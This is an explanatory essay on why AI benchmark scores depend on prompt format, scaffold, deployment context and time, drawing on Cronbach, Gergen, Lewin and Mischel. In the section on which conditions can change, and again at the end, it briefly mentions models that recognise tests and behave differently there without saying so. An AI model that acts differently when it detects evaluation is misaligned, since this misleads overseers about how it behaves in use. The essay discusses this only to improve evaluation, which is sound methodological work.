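# Context-dependence of AI evaluation results and which general claims survive it

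## What it means for an evaluation result to depend on context

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its performance. Developers, governments and buyers use the scores to decide which model is better, or whether a model is safe enough to release. Those decisions usually concern conditions the evaluation did not include, such as other prompts, other users or a later date. A model's score can change under those conditions, and the kind of change in conditions determines how useful the original score still is.

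### Two models and two formats

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B answer the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with lettered answer options and once with numbered ones. Nothing else differs between the runs.

| | Lettered options | Numbered options | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Model B | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| Average | 77 | 73 | 75 |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other. The main effect of format is 4 points, because the two models together average 77 with letters and 73 with numbers. The main effect of model is zero. Someone who saw only the averages would call the models equal, although A leads by 6 points with letters and B leads by 6 points with numbers.

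The averages hide an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. To measure it, take what the switch from letters to numbers costs each model and subtract one cost from the other:

(80 − 70) − (74 − 76) = 10 − (−2) = 12

If the switch had lowered both models' scores by the same number of points, the contrast would be zero, and the averages would give a fair comparison in either format. Here the interaction is three times as large as the main effect of format. It is also large enough to reverse the order of the two models, which makes it a crossover interaction. A condition that changes the size or direction of an effect is called a moderator, so option format moderates the difference between A and B.

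When two models' ranking reverses between question formats, which model is better overall depends on how often each format occurs. Suppose model A leads by 6 points on questions with lettered options and trails by 6 on questions without them. If a share *p* of real questions has lettered options, A's expected lead is 6*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 6 points, which is positive only when *p* is above one half.

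Interactions without a crossover are harder to interpret, because they can depend on the units of the score. Suppose the switch takes one model from 80 to 60 and another from 40 to 30. The models lose different numbers of points, which is an interaction, but each loses a quarter of its score, so the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, explains that an order-preserving change of scale can remove any interaction whose lines do not cross on a graph, but not one that reverses an order. According to the genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, any non-linear change of scale will also create interactions in data that had none, given a large enough sample. A reversal in the ranking of two models is therefore firmer evidence of context-dependence than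 a difference in how far their scores fall.

### Model, scaffold and context

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. When an item has one right answer, a program can compare the model's answer with a key. For open-ended work such as essays and conversations, evaluators often use a judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a system in use as

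B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. S is the scaffold, the software around the model: its prompt, memory, document retrieval, user interface and tools. C is the deployment context, meaning the users, the task domain and the arrangements for oversight. A broader sense of "context" is more useful for evaluation. It covers everything except the model, which means S, C and the date.

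The argument for the notation starts from two medical systems built on identical weights. When a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, one system passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the weights alone could tell these systems apart, so a claim about either of them needs evidence about S and C, or a reason to think that S and C do not matter.

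The same authors also measured how model and scaffold interact. They collected 180 transcripts from three models under four scaffolds. Two coders, who did not know which scaffold produced each transcript, rated how well the output helped a user to check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. A scaffold written to encourage this kind of help raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under every scaffold. Llama 4 Scout did best as a plain chatbot, though its scores varied little. The scaffold's effect on Claude was therefore 1.58 points larger than its effect on GPT-4o. That exact figure means little, because each pairing of model and scaffold had only about 15 transcripts on average and Claude had reached the top of the scale, but the difference is still too large to be due to chance.

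The formula doesn't specify how much B changes when S or C changes, and for some behaviours B may barely change. The formula's inputs are also not independent of one another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what people type next may depend on the model's earlier responses, the interface and the workflow. A new model may therefore change what users ask as well as the answers they get, so a log of past conversations is not enough to establish what future users will ask.

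### Which conditions can change

The prompt is the easiest condition to vary. An evaluator can reword a question or change its layout without changing the task, as in the invented example.

Another condition is whether the model is being tested or is in real use. Test items often contain cues that real requests lack, and a model that notices them may behave differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national bodies and the European Union, treats such cues as a threat to the value of test results. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

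Tasks also differ, even when they share a label such as "reasoning" or "honesty". A model that reasons well about chemistry may reason badly about contracts, and one that admits its mistakes in a quiz may hide them in a long programming task.

Results also depend on the users and the tools. An expert and a beginner get different results from the same system, and an agent with a large budget can try more approaches than one that has to stop early. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), up to 50 million. A test that stops far below that figure will understate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

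Finally, results depend on when the evaluation is run, because developers update models, users learn new habits, and benchmark questions end up in training data. Even on a single day, one model name can refer to different systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one stores the weights at lower precision.

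### Cronbach's four elements

Psychologists and education researchers faced the same problem long before language models. The psychologist Lee Cronbach observed that every experiment involves particular units (usually people), treatments, observations of outcomes, and settings. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) adopt his list in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* and discuss a hospital trial that fits it. Each of the four elements has a counterpart in an AI evaluation.

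| Element | In the hospital trial | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Patients awaiting abdominal or thoracic surgery | The models under test |
| Treatments | A short course from nurses, with a tour of the hospital | The prompt, scaffold and tools |
| Outcomes | Ten measures, including a count of painkillers used | Scores on the items, from an answer key or a judge |
| Settings | One hospital in Montreal | Test or real use, task domain, oversight and date |

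Which parts of an evaluation count as the units and which as the treatment depends on the question. In a trial of whether an AI assistant helps lawyers, the lawyers are the units and the assistant is the treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading any single such trial as evidence about one specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

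Cronbach folded time into the treatment, the observations or the setting. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, make it a separate element and add another for the mechanism that produces an effect. They argue that leaving time out means assuming that effects do not change, that the population stays the same, and that researchers can already identify and measure everything that might distort the result. Those are poor assumptions for products that developers revise every few months. They also warn that elements can interact, so a finding may hold when either the date or the way of measuring the outcome changes, but fail when both change.

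Cronbach used the initials of the four elements to separate what a researcher observed from what the researcher wants to know. In Shadish and colleagues' version, lower-case *utos* stands for the particular people, treatments, measures and settings in the study. Capital UTOS stands for the domain in question, and *UTOS, with an asterisk, stands for cases that nobody observed directly. In the invented example, *utos* is models A and B, two option formats, one list of questions and the day of the test. UTOS might be all multiple-choice questions of similar content and difficulty. A customer who types a rambling complaint into a chat window belongs to *UTOS.

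External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings, materials and times. It can involve generalising from one specific case to another, as well as from a narrow case to a broad one. For example, Shadish and colleagues imagine a reader who knows how a preschool programme affected the reading scores of poor Black children in Memphis in the 1980s, and who wants to predict its effect on the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. People often use AI benchmarks in this way, because a company that reads a score wants to know how the system will perform with its own customers and software.

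### Three reasons a score can change

Model A's hypothetical fall from 80 to 70 has at least three possible explanations. One is that the model may have behaved differently, for instance because numbered options led it to pick wrong answers to questions it had got right with lettered ones. Only this explanation concerns B, the behaviour itself.

Alternatively, the scoring may have differed. Suppose the marking program recognises "C" as an answer but not "3". Model A could then choose the same options in both runs and still lose 10 points. Real scoring methods do disagree about identical behaviour. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares a benchmark's built-in scoring, model judges and another kind of check on 2,160 recorded episodes from tau2-bench, in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer. The methods did not always agree, and a widely used one missed a serious type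 of failure. The strongest judge's results also changed with the information in its prompt. The study covers two customer-service domains and two models from one family. The paper says that the exact rate of disagreement is unlikely to hold elsewhere, but that the blind spot in the scoring will probably remain a problem.

Or chance varied. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of a score of 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If the four runs in the example were independent, the standard error of the 12-point contrast would be 8.6 points, and luck could easily produce the whole reversal. With 1,000 questions it would be 2.7 points, and luck would be a poor explanation. (Using the same questions in all four runs generally reduces the error, because a hard question tends to pull every score down together.)

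How much chance affects a result also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on one fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a different sample of questions might have favoured the other model. Results also vary between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with their results on the argument questions, their results on the table questions were more consistent on any given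 question but varied more from one question to the next.

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these sources, and about which changes in conditions a general claim can survive. Some argue that every general claim is limited because model, scaffold and context interact in so many ways that a result describes the combination tested and becomes less trustworthy with each change to that combination.

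Others hold that stable processes underlie the variation. One mechanism can produce different behaviour under different conditions, so a researcher who understands the mechanism can predict behaviour in untested contexts.

A third group attributes much of the variation to measurement error, caused by too few items, a single prompt or an unreliable judge. If they are right, better measurement would make many apparent effects of context shrink or disappear. Generalizability theory, a statistical method that splits the variance in scores among such sources, could help with this.

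## The case that interactions limit general claims

Lee Cronbach, who did most to develop this view, was at first optimistic about interactions. His presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1957), described a field split between two kinds of researcher. Experimental psychologists change the conditions, compare average results, and count differences between people as error. Correlational psychologists, including the makers of aptitude tests, study existing differences between people. They want everyone to face the same conditions, so they count variation in conditions as error. Because each group disregarded what the other studied, neither was well placed to notice a condition that helps some people and harms others.

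### Matching treatments to people

The split caused practical problems. An experimenter who wanted better arithmetic lessons would look for the method with the highest average result. A tester would accept the existing method and select the pupils likely to do well with it. Cronbach wanted to give each pupil the method that suited them, which requires knowing how each method's results vary with aptitude.

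As an invented example, suppose pupils' aptitude scores *x* are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Method C produces an exam mark of 50 + 2*x*, and method D produces 32 + 5*x*. C averages 60 and D averages 57, so an experimenter would recommend C for everyone. But D produces higher marks for pupils who score above 6. If those pupils get D and the rest get C, the average rises to 62.4.

The gain depends on the crossing, because if D were worse than C at every level of aptitude, an aptitude test might predict pupils' marks very well and still be useless for choosing between the methods. Cronbach, a specialist in testing, accepted that a general intelligence test is probably the wrong test for deciding which course a pupil should take, since it predicts success in all subjects. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts a model's success equally well under every scaffold can't help a developer choose a scaffold.

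Cronbach's main example of an interaction came from Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Böhm showed children a sound film while matched groups read the text of its soundtrack. Average comprehension was nearly the same, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with comprehension of the film and only 0.30 with comprehension of the text. The difference appeared at every age. If comprehension scores were about equally spread out in the two groups, high scorers on the mental test did better with the film and low scorers did better with the text. Cronbach had no explanation for this, and he got the 0.77 figure through personal communication. He also admitted that his whole argument assumed that such interactions exist.

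In 1957 he still expected interactions to lead to general laws that described people and situations together. Researchers would need to classify situations as carefully as they already classified people. He tried this on data from a stress study, grouping four tasks by the bodily changes they produced. Mental tests had much the same effect as putting a foot in ice water. He thought that with enough groupings like this, a psychologist could place a new situation among familiar ones and predict how a given person would behave in it.

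### Why generalizations decay

Cronbach and the educational psychologist Richard Snow later reviewed the research on matching treatments to aptitudes. They concluded that the interactions were real, but similar studies often found different interactions. In a 1975 sequel to his address, Cronbach argued that an interaction may itself depend on a further condition. For example, a teaching method might suit anxious pupils under one teacher and confident pupils under another, and that difference between teachers might depend on the school.

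Suppose that the questions in the invented example of models A and B were in English, and that switching from lettered to numbered options lowered A's score by 12 points more than B's. Suppose also that with Spanish questions, the same switch lowers A's score by 12 points less than B's. The interaction between model and format is then large in each language but averages to zero across the two. A researcher who tested only in English would report a real interaction but would be wrong to assume that it held in Spanish.

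With *k* factors that each have two levels, there are 2ᵏ combinations of conditions and 2ᵏ − *k* − 1 possible interactions. Ten factors give 1,024 combinations and 1,013 possible interactions, only 45 of which involve two factors. Interactions among more factors also need more data to measure. With 100 questions per run, the standard error of the original 12-point contrast was 8.6 points. Comparing that contrast between two languages takes eight runs instead of four, and the standard error rises to about 12 points. Reducing it to 8.6 again would take 200 questions per run, or four times as many answers in total as the original contrast.

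Time adds to the difficulty because unrecorded conditions keep changing. Hogarth (1985), in *Why Bother with Experiments?*, quotes Cronbach's summary, "Generalizations decay." A conclusion that fits the facts well at first may explain little of the variation some years later, and "ultimately it is only valid as history". Cronbach borrowed the idea of a half-life from radioactivity and wrote that "the more open a system, the shorter the half-life of relations within it", where an open system is one that outside influences can reach. Statements about electrons last a long time because physicists can treat the processes they study as steady, but social behaviour is rarely isolated enough for that.

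Hogarth, who studied how people make decisions, illustrates the point with a match. Striking it produces a flame, but only where there is oxygen. The rule that struck matches light seems general because oxygen is nearly everywhere. If oxygen levels varied from street to street, the rule would often fail, even though the matches were chemically the same.

Cronbach's remedy was for researchers to begin by explaining what happened in one setting. They should record the controlled variables and, with equal care, the uncontrolled conditions, the participants' characteristics and anything that happened during the treatment or measurement. In the next setting, they should describe and interpret the effect afresh, allowing for local causes. On this plan, "generalization comes late, and the exception is taken as seriously as the rule". An AI evaluator following this advice would study why an agent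 succeeded or failed in one company's workflow, then do the same in a second company, before averaging the two success rates.

Hogarth agreed that researchers should pay attention to conditions, but he didn't think they should delay generalizing. In his view every generalization is a working hypothesis, and even a rough one is useful early because it helps researchers decide what to study next. Researchers in his own field had not varied the conditions enough. They had proposed many competing models of choice to explain the same few results, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had reported. Yet Hogarth knew of two unpublished studies in which a prediction of Kahneman and Tversky's theory failed when the experimenters changed the size of the payoffs.

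### Findings that change the people they describe

The social psychologist Kenneth Gergen gave another reason why general claims decay. In *Social Psychology As History* (1973), he argued that research on social behaviour is mainly a record of its own period. Cronbach's 1975 article cites Gergen's.

Gergen's doubts began with one of his own experiments, which he describes in *Social Psychology as Social Construction*. An interviewer asked students to evaluate themselves and subtly agreed whenever they said something positive. The students' self-ratings rose during the interview and were still higher than a control group's in a private test afterwards. Gergen told another group that the interviewer was practising a technique, and as he had predicted, the praise had little effect on them. He then realised that the praise had been insincere in every group, because he had arranged all of it.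 Its effect depended on how the students interpreted it, and people's interpretations change from one period to another.

The 1973 article, available in French as *La psychologie sociale comme histoire* (2007), turns this worry into two arguments. One is that people can read a psychologist's theory and act on it, whereas a chemist's theory has no effect on the chemicals. For example, experiments of the time had found that groups made riskier decisions after a discussion. Researchers hid this from their subjects, who might compensate if they knew. If it became common knowledge, no uninformed subjects would be left, and compensating might become normal.

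People may also have a motive to prove a theory wrong. Psychological labels often carry a judgement, so women who read that they are easier to persuade than men may deliberately resist persuasion, and the correlation between sex and persuadability could vanish or reverse. Another motive is that being predictable makes a person easier to manipulate. Gergen inferred that a powerful theory may fail sooner than a weak one, since more people will hear of it and have reason to resist it.

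Gergen argued that people can react even to a theory of how people react to theories, so such a theory may not save general laws. A parent who has learned that rewards make a child stubborn may pretend not to care what the child does, and the child may see through the pretence. Each new theory of the reaction can provoke another reaction, with no obvious end.

Gergen's other argument is about cultural change and would hold even if nobody read psychology. Many theories rest on learned habits, such as judging oneself against others or obeying authority, and a society can unlearn them. His clearest evidence was research on political activism in the United States, where the characteristics that predicted activism early in the Vietnam War differed from those that predicted it later. He applied the argument even to the principle that rewards increase behaviour. The principle may hold in every period,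 but what counts as a reward changes. Gergen thought that appeals to national pride had motivated adolescents in the 1940s but would put off those of his own day.

Gergen expected findings about colour vision and memory, which have a biological basis, to be much less affected by publicity and culture than findings about social behaviour. He thought research on social behaviour should aim less at prediction and more at making people aware of what might be influencing them. Critics such as Manis (1975), in *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"*, suggested in reply that the processes behind social behaviour may be stable even when the behaviour is not.

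### Identical weights and different behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues base the AI version of the case on identifiability rather than on any theory of human nature. Evidence identifies a quantity when it is compatible with only one value of that quantity. They argue that tests of a model do not identify the behaviour of a system built on it, and they use their pair of medical systems as the proof.

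Call the shared weights *m* and the shared context *c*. Scaffold *s*₁ returns the model's first answer, and *s*₂ adds the clarification step, in which the model asks about the patient. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Any test of the weights alone gives the same result for both systems, because the weights are the same.
2. The two systems respond differently to the same question about a drug interaction, so f(*m*, *s*₁, *c*) differs from f(*m*, *s*₂, *c*).
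3. A rule that predicted behaviour from the test of the weights would have to make the same prediction for both systems, and it would be wrong about at least one.

The conclusion fails only if scaffold and context stay fixed or make no difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues say neither is usually true of systems in use.

Evaluators can't really test weights alone, since a model needs input to produce anything. A benchmark score is closer to f(*m*, *s*₀, *c*₀), where *s*₀ and *c*₀ are the benchmark's own scaffold and context. Vishwarupe and colleagues call such scores response-level evidence. They distinguish it from evidence about longer interactions with users and about a whole deployment, including its workflow and oversight. They propose that anyone who claims a system is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as people intend, should say which level the evidence comes from.

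Two trained coders from outside the team rated 16 existing benchmarks on eight features of interaction, such as whether the benchmark scores a model's requests for clarification. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. WildBench draws on more than a million logs of people talking to chatbots, but it still scores single responses against a checklist.

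This audit shows that the benchmarks leave out much of what happens between a system and its users. Because the coders read documentation and ran no models, the audit can't show how much scores would change if the benchmarks included those interactions.

Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that if every deployment is unique, nobody can compare models from different laboratories. They propose testing each model under the same small set of scaffolds and publishing a profile of results, with a statement of which deployments the evidence covers. This is sensible, but it still relies on some generalization. Results under four standard scaffolds are useful to a hospital that uses a fifth only if the fifth resembles the others in the ways that affect results.

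### How much the argument proves

The proof is valid, and it shows that a benchmark score can't establish a deployed system's behaviour without some assumption about scaffold and context. But the proof needs only one pair of systems that differ, so it doesn't show how often systems differ or by how much.

Partial knowledge may be enough for a decision. Suppose a model scores 80 on a safety test and a hospital requires at least 70. If experience with similar systems shows that changing the scaffold moves this score by no more than 5 points, the hospital can expect a result between 75 and 85 and can go ahead without knowing exactly how the model will behave. If scaffolds move the score by as much as 30 points, the hospital learns very little from the test. The decision therefore depends on measuring how much scaffolds change the score.

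The medical example also involves only one model. It shows that scaffolds affect behaviour, but showing an interaction requires at least two models that respond differently to the same change. If the clarification step makes every model ask about allergies, it could change all their scores without changing their ranking. The separate experiment with 180 transcripts does provide evidence of an interaction, for three models and one kind of behaviour.

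The effect of a scaffold also depends on which behaviour is measured. A clarification step is designed to make the system request more information, so it was bound to have a large effect on how often the system does so. It might have much less effect on whether the model can identify two particular drugs as dangerous together. A claim about that ability could therefore still hold after a change of scaffold, even if a claim about how the model interacts with doctors no longer did.

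The argument applies to tests of deployed systems as well as tests of models. A hospital that evaluates its complete system in March has evidence about how that system works with that month's doctors and patients. To rely on the result in September, the hospital must assume that any changes since March don't matter much. Testing the deployed system still requires such assumptions, but they are usually more plausible because less has changed.

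The older arguments also leave open how large interactions are. Ten factors have 1,013 possible interactions, but most could be close to zero. Interactions that depend on further interactions could explain the conflicting studies that discouraged Cronbach, but so could small samples and noisy tests. According to *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a psychology methods paper, a score's upper and lower limits can make interactions appear or disappear, as its units can. A model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve with a better prompt, so a weaker model may gain more points from it even if the prompt helps both in the same way.

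Most of Gergen's examples describe what might happen. He gives a reason why women might come to resist persuasion after reading about the research, but no data showing that they did. The change in what predicted activism is better evidence, although one would expect attitudes to shift quickly during a war that divided the country.

Cronbach's idea of open systems fits AI only in part. An evaluator who has kept a model's weights and test software can run the same test again years later, which no psychologist can do with a classroom. AI systems are open because their users and tools change and developers update them. How quickly these changes make results out of date is an empirical question.

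The view that interactions limit general claims could become impossible to refute. When a general claim fails, its defender can always add a condition ("this holds if the prompt is in English and the user is an expert"). Gergen (1976), in *Social Psychology, Science And History*, objected that a theory which keeps gaining such qualifications can no longer be tested. The objection applies equally to someone who blames every conflicting result on an interaction that nobody has found. To make the claim testable, that person would have to name the moderator before the next study and predict which way the result will change.

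## The case that stable processes underlie the variation

Several social psychologists accepted Gergen's examples of changing behaviour but rejected his conclusion. Barry Schlenker, who defended general theory in 1974 and again in 1976, thought Gergen had chosen examples at the wrong level of abstraction. Which characteristics predicted activism during the Vietnam War is a specific finding, of the kind any social scientist would expect to vary. A theory should be more abstract and explain why such findings vary. Berg (1979), in *Crisis or Quandary in Social Psychology*, lists the lasting regularities Schlenker proposed: people judge themselves by comparison with others, weigh what they give against what they get, and share some patterns of behaviour with other animals.

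Schlenker also wanted theories to include historical circumstances as conditions, in the form "if X, then Y". Whether people have read about a finding could be one of these conditions. For example, if women resist persuasion after reading that they are easy to persuade, a general theory could include a rule about how people respond to unflattering descriptions of themselves.

### Stable processes and changing contents

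In his 1975 comment on Gergen, Melvin Manis distinguished psychological processes from the contents they act on. What counts as a reward differs between societies, but the laws of reinforcement, which describe how rewards affect behaviour, may be the same in all of them. Similarly, Manis argued, parents' child-rearing habits change from one generation to the next, but each generation may be following the advice of experts it trusts. The habits would then change with the experts' advice, while the process of persuasion stayed the same.

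Gergen had already granted that the principle of reward might hold in every period. The remaining dispute was whether the principle is useful to someone who doesn't know what people find rewarding. If a researcher calls praise a reward only after seeing that it increased some behaviour, the principle is true by definition and predicts nothing. The researcher could avoid this circularity by finding out what makes pupils more punctual and then predicting that the same thing will make them do more homework. The child-rearing example also needs independent information about which experts parents trust and what those experts have begun to recommend.

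### Lewin's surface and underlying laws

Kurt Lewin had made a related distinction in Berlin in the 1920s, using terms from biology. An organism's phenotype is its observable form, and its genotype is the inherited makeup behind that form. Lewin called behaviour as it appears phenotypic and the process that produces it genotypic. Brown (1929), in *The Methods of Kurt Lewin in the Psychology of Action and Affection*, gives the example of an embarrassed child, who may blush or may become loud and assertive. The same process produces both reactions. Acted emotion looks like real emotion but comes from a different process.

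The same result can also have different causes. Two language models might both score 90% on a set of arithmetic problems, one by calculating and the other by recalling answers from its training data. If an evaluator changed the numbers in the problems, the first model should keep its score, while the second should lose most of its marks.

Lewin thought that surface regularities made poor laws, since a headache or a wandering mind was enough to break them. He wanted laws without exceptions, like those of physics. Miller and Laurin (2025), in *History of Social Psychology*, describe his debt to Galileo. A leaf and a stone fall from a tree at different speeds, but under Galileo's law of falling bodies they would accelerate equally in a vacuum. Galileo did not discover this law by cataloguing falls under natural conditions, where a vacuum hardly ever occurs. For Lewin, it did not matter how often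 the ideal case occurs. Once a physicist adds a rule for air resistance, the law helps to explain why the leaf takes longer.

A universal law can therefore have conditions. Hogarth's rule about matches holds everywhere once it includes the condition "if there is enough oxygen", because the moderator is then part of the rule. A claim that includes its moderator is a contingent generalization. "Model A leads with lettered options and trails with numbered ones" is another example, but it covers only two formats and can't predict the result with a third. An evaluator would have to know why the format matters to extend the claim.

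Lewin's work on intentions shows how a theory of the process can help. People who have posted a letter pass the next postbox without a thought. They also feel no urge to post anything if a friend has taken the letter for them, although they never carried out the act they had imagined. This contradicts the association theory of Lewin's time, which held that planning to post a letter links an imagined postbox with the act of posting, so that the sight of a real postbox triggers the act. On that theory, posting the letter should strengthen the link, and the person should feel an urge to post something at the next box.

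Lewin proposed that an intention, such as the intention to send a letter, creates a psychological tension that disappears once the letter is sent by any route. If so, someone who has to break off a task should tend to return to it, because the tension remains. According to Brown, Lewin's student Maria Ovsiankina found in experiments that people did resume such tasks.

### Simple processes in complicated surroundings

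Hogarth applied similar reasoning to research on decisions, where experimenters had found that seemingly minor changes to a task could greatly change people's responses. He thought the mind could still have general principles, because a few simple processes can produce complicated behaviour when they operate under many different conditions. He therefore advised researchers to look for a small number of principles and to vary the conditions systematically.

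This is why he disagreed with Cronbach's advice to generalize late. An early hypothesis can save a lot of work. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 combinations, but a researcher who suspects that only two of the factors matter can begin by testing the four combinations of those two, then change the other eight in a few further runs to check that they have no effect.

One of Hogarth's examples is a 1985 paper by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha on "confirmation bias". Many psychologists believed that people test their ideas badly because they look for cases that would confirm them. Klayman and Ha analysed this strategy in different environments and found that it is the more appropriate one under fairly common conditions. A person who always uses it could therefore look foolish in one experiment and sensible in another.

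### One person, different responses

Personality psychologists had a similar problem with people. Someone who is friendlier than most at work may be less friendly than most at a party, and a century of research had found that how people rank on a trait changes a good deal between situations. Psychologists usually averaged each person's behaviour over many situations and treated the rest of the variation as error. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) argued that this discards information, because the way a person's behaviour varies can be as characteristic as its average.

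Suppose Ana likes company and Ben prefers to be left alone. Each rates their irritation from 0 to 10 on two days at work. On one day colleagues hardly speak to them, which counts as 1 on a ten-point scale of social contact. On the other, colleagues talk to them constantly, which counts as 9.

| | Quiet day (contact 1) | Sociable day (contact 9) | Average irritation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 1 | 4 |
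| Ben | 1 | 7 | 4 |

A psychologist who looked only at the averages would conclude that Ana and Ben are equally irritable. The interaction is (7 − 1) − (1 − 7) = 12 points, and their order reverses completely. Yet a single rule can produce all four scores:

irritation = |contact wanted − contact received|

Ana wants a contact level of 8 and Ben wants 2. Neither the rule nor their preferences change between the two days. The rule also predicts scores for days nobody has observed. When contact is 5, both should score 3. When it is 3, Ana should score 5 and Ben 1.

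Mischel and Shoda describe personality as a network of interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and plans. Features of a situation activate some parts of the network, and those parts activate or suppress others. The connections stay much the same within a person but differ between people. Each person therefore has a stable set of if-then responses. For example, if colleagues ignore Ana, she becomes irritated, and if they talk to her, she relaxes.

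They tested the idea by observing children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in five situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult praised them. The researchers compared each child's behaviour with the average for all the children in the same situation. This removed differences that everyone shared, such as a tendency to be more aggressive when teased than when praised.

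The researchers then compared each child's pattern in one set of encounters with that child's pattern in a separate set. If the variation around a child's average were only noise, the correlation between the two patterns should have averaged zero. It averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for helpful or friendly talk, all statistically significant. One child was unusually aggressive when an adult gave a warning, while another was unusually aggressive when a peer approached in a friendly way.

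These results are good evidence against treating all such variation as error, but much weaker evidence that anyone could predict a child's behaviour. A correlation of 0.47 means that one pattern accounts for about 22% of the variance in the other, and 0.19 means less than 4%. The comparison also covered only one camp and five kinds of encounter, so it does not show that the patterns would reappear at school.

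To make their findings easier to apply elsewhere, Mischel and Shoda chose situations by their psychological features, such as teasing, which can happen anywhere. Earlier studies had often defined a situation as a place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork, but knowing how a child behaves in woodwork is of little use in other settings. AI evaluators have a similar choice. They can report that a model does badly on a benchmark, which applies to one list of questions, or that it gives way when a user confidently states a wrong answer, which they can check in any conversation.

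Mischel and Shoda also simulated 100 people in 15 situations, giving each person a fixed network whose connections differed from those of the others. The patterns had an average stability of 0.66, although this number depends on how much randomness the simulation includes. The simulated people also differed in their average behaviour, even though nothing in the program represented a general disposition, so a stable average score does not prove that a general trait produced it.

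The theory can predict only so much from the situation alone. A person may react differently to the same colleague in the same office on two days because their mood has changed. This is less of a problem for a language model with fixed weights, since an evaluator can record its entire input and repeat the run to see how much the output varies by chance.

### Gergen's reply

By 1976 Gergen had concluded that appealing to underlying processes does little to help prediction. He allowed that a general theory may remain useful for explaining events. But in his view social life is so complex that researchers can find support for nearly any regularity they propose, and they have to keep negotiating after the event what the regularity is. For example, a psychologist might call praise a reward only after it has worked, but could just as easily explain a failure by saying that the praise embarrassed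 the person.

Berg illustrates the problem with two hypothetical studies. In the first, from 1965, more educated people are less authoritarian. In the second, from 1985, the relation has disappeared. A defender of general theory could say that education reduces authoritarianism under the conditions of 1965 but not under those of 1985, perhaps because less educated people had heard of the finding, taken it as criticism and changed their answers. But the 1965 result might have been spurious. "The conditions of 1985" could also mean anything that was true that year, so a defender could explain away the failure of any earlier finding in the same way.

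Manis replied to Gergen in *Is Social Psychology Really Different?* (1976) that every science has this difficulty. Any test of a general theory relies on assumptions about the measuring instruments and local conditions, so when a prediction fails, either the theory or one of those assumptions could be wrong. That is true, but scientists can often check the assumptions separately. When a struck match fails to light, a chemist can measure the oxygen without striking another match. A social psychologist who blames publicity for the 1985 result could ask people whether they had heard of the research, and check whether the old relation still holds among those who had not.

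Berg points out that neither side can win the argument on principle. No matter how many stable processes psychologists find, those processes might change under some unforeseen condition, and an undiscovered order might underlie even highly variable behaviour.

### Predicting the variation in advance

Supporters of a stable process, like people who attribute the variation to interactions, must make their predictions before they see the results. Doing so can settle the disagreement in particular cases. A process explains variation only if it predicts which contexts will change behaviour and in which direction. It must also predict which contexts will make no difference, because a process that could produce any change in any context would fit every result.

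Consider again the invented model A, which scored 80 with lettered options and 70 with numbered ones. A might have learned from old exam papers to associate answers with letters, it might confuse the option numbers with numbers in the questions, the marking program might misread numerals, or the difference might be due to chance. All four explanations fit the fall from 80 to 70, so the fall gives no reason to prefer the first. However, they make different predictions about further runs. In the last two columns of the table, a loss means a lower score than A gets on the same new questions with lettered options.

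| Explanation | Re-mark the old numbered answers by hand | New questions, numbered options, marked by hand | New questions, unlabelled options, marked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relies on letters | Still 70 | Loss | Loss |
| A confuses option numbers with other numbers | Still 70 | Loss | No loss |
| The program misreads numerals | About 80 | No loss | No loss |
| Chance | Still 70 | No loss on average | No loss on average |

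No two rows are the same, so with enough questions the three checks could separate the four explanations. Anyone who attributes a change in behaviour to evaluation awareness, meaning that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, should likewise specify which cues will change the behaviour and how.

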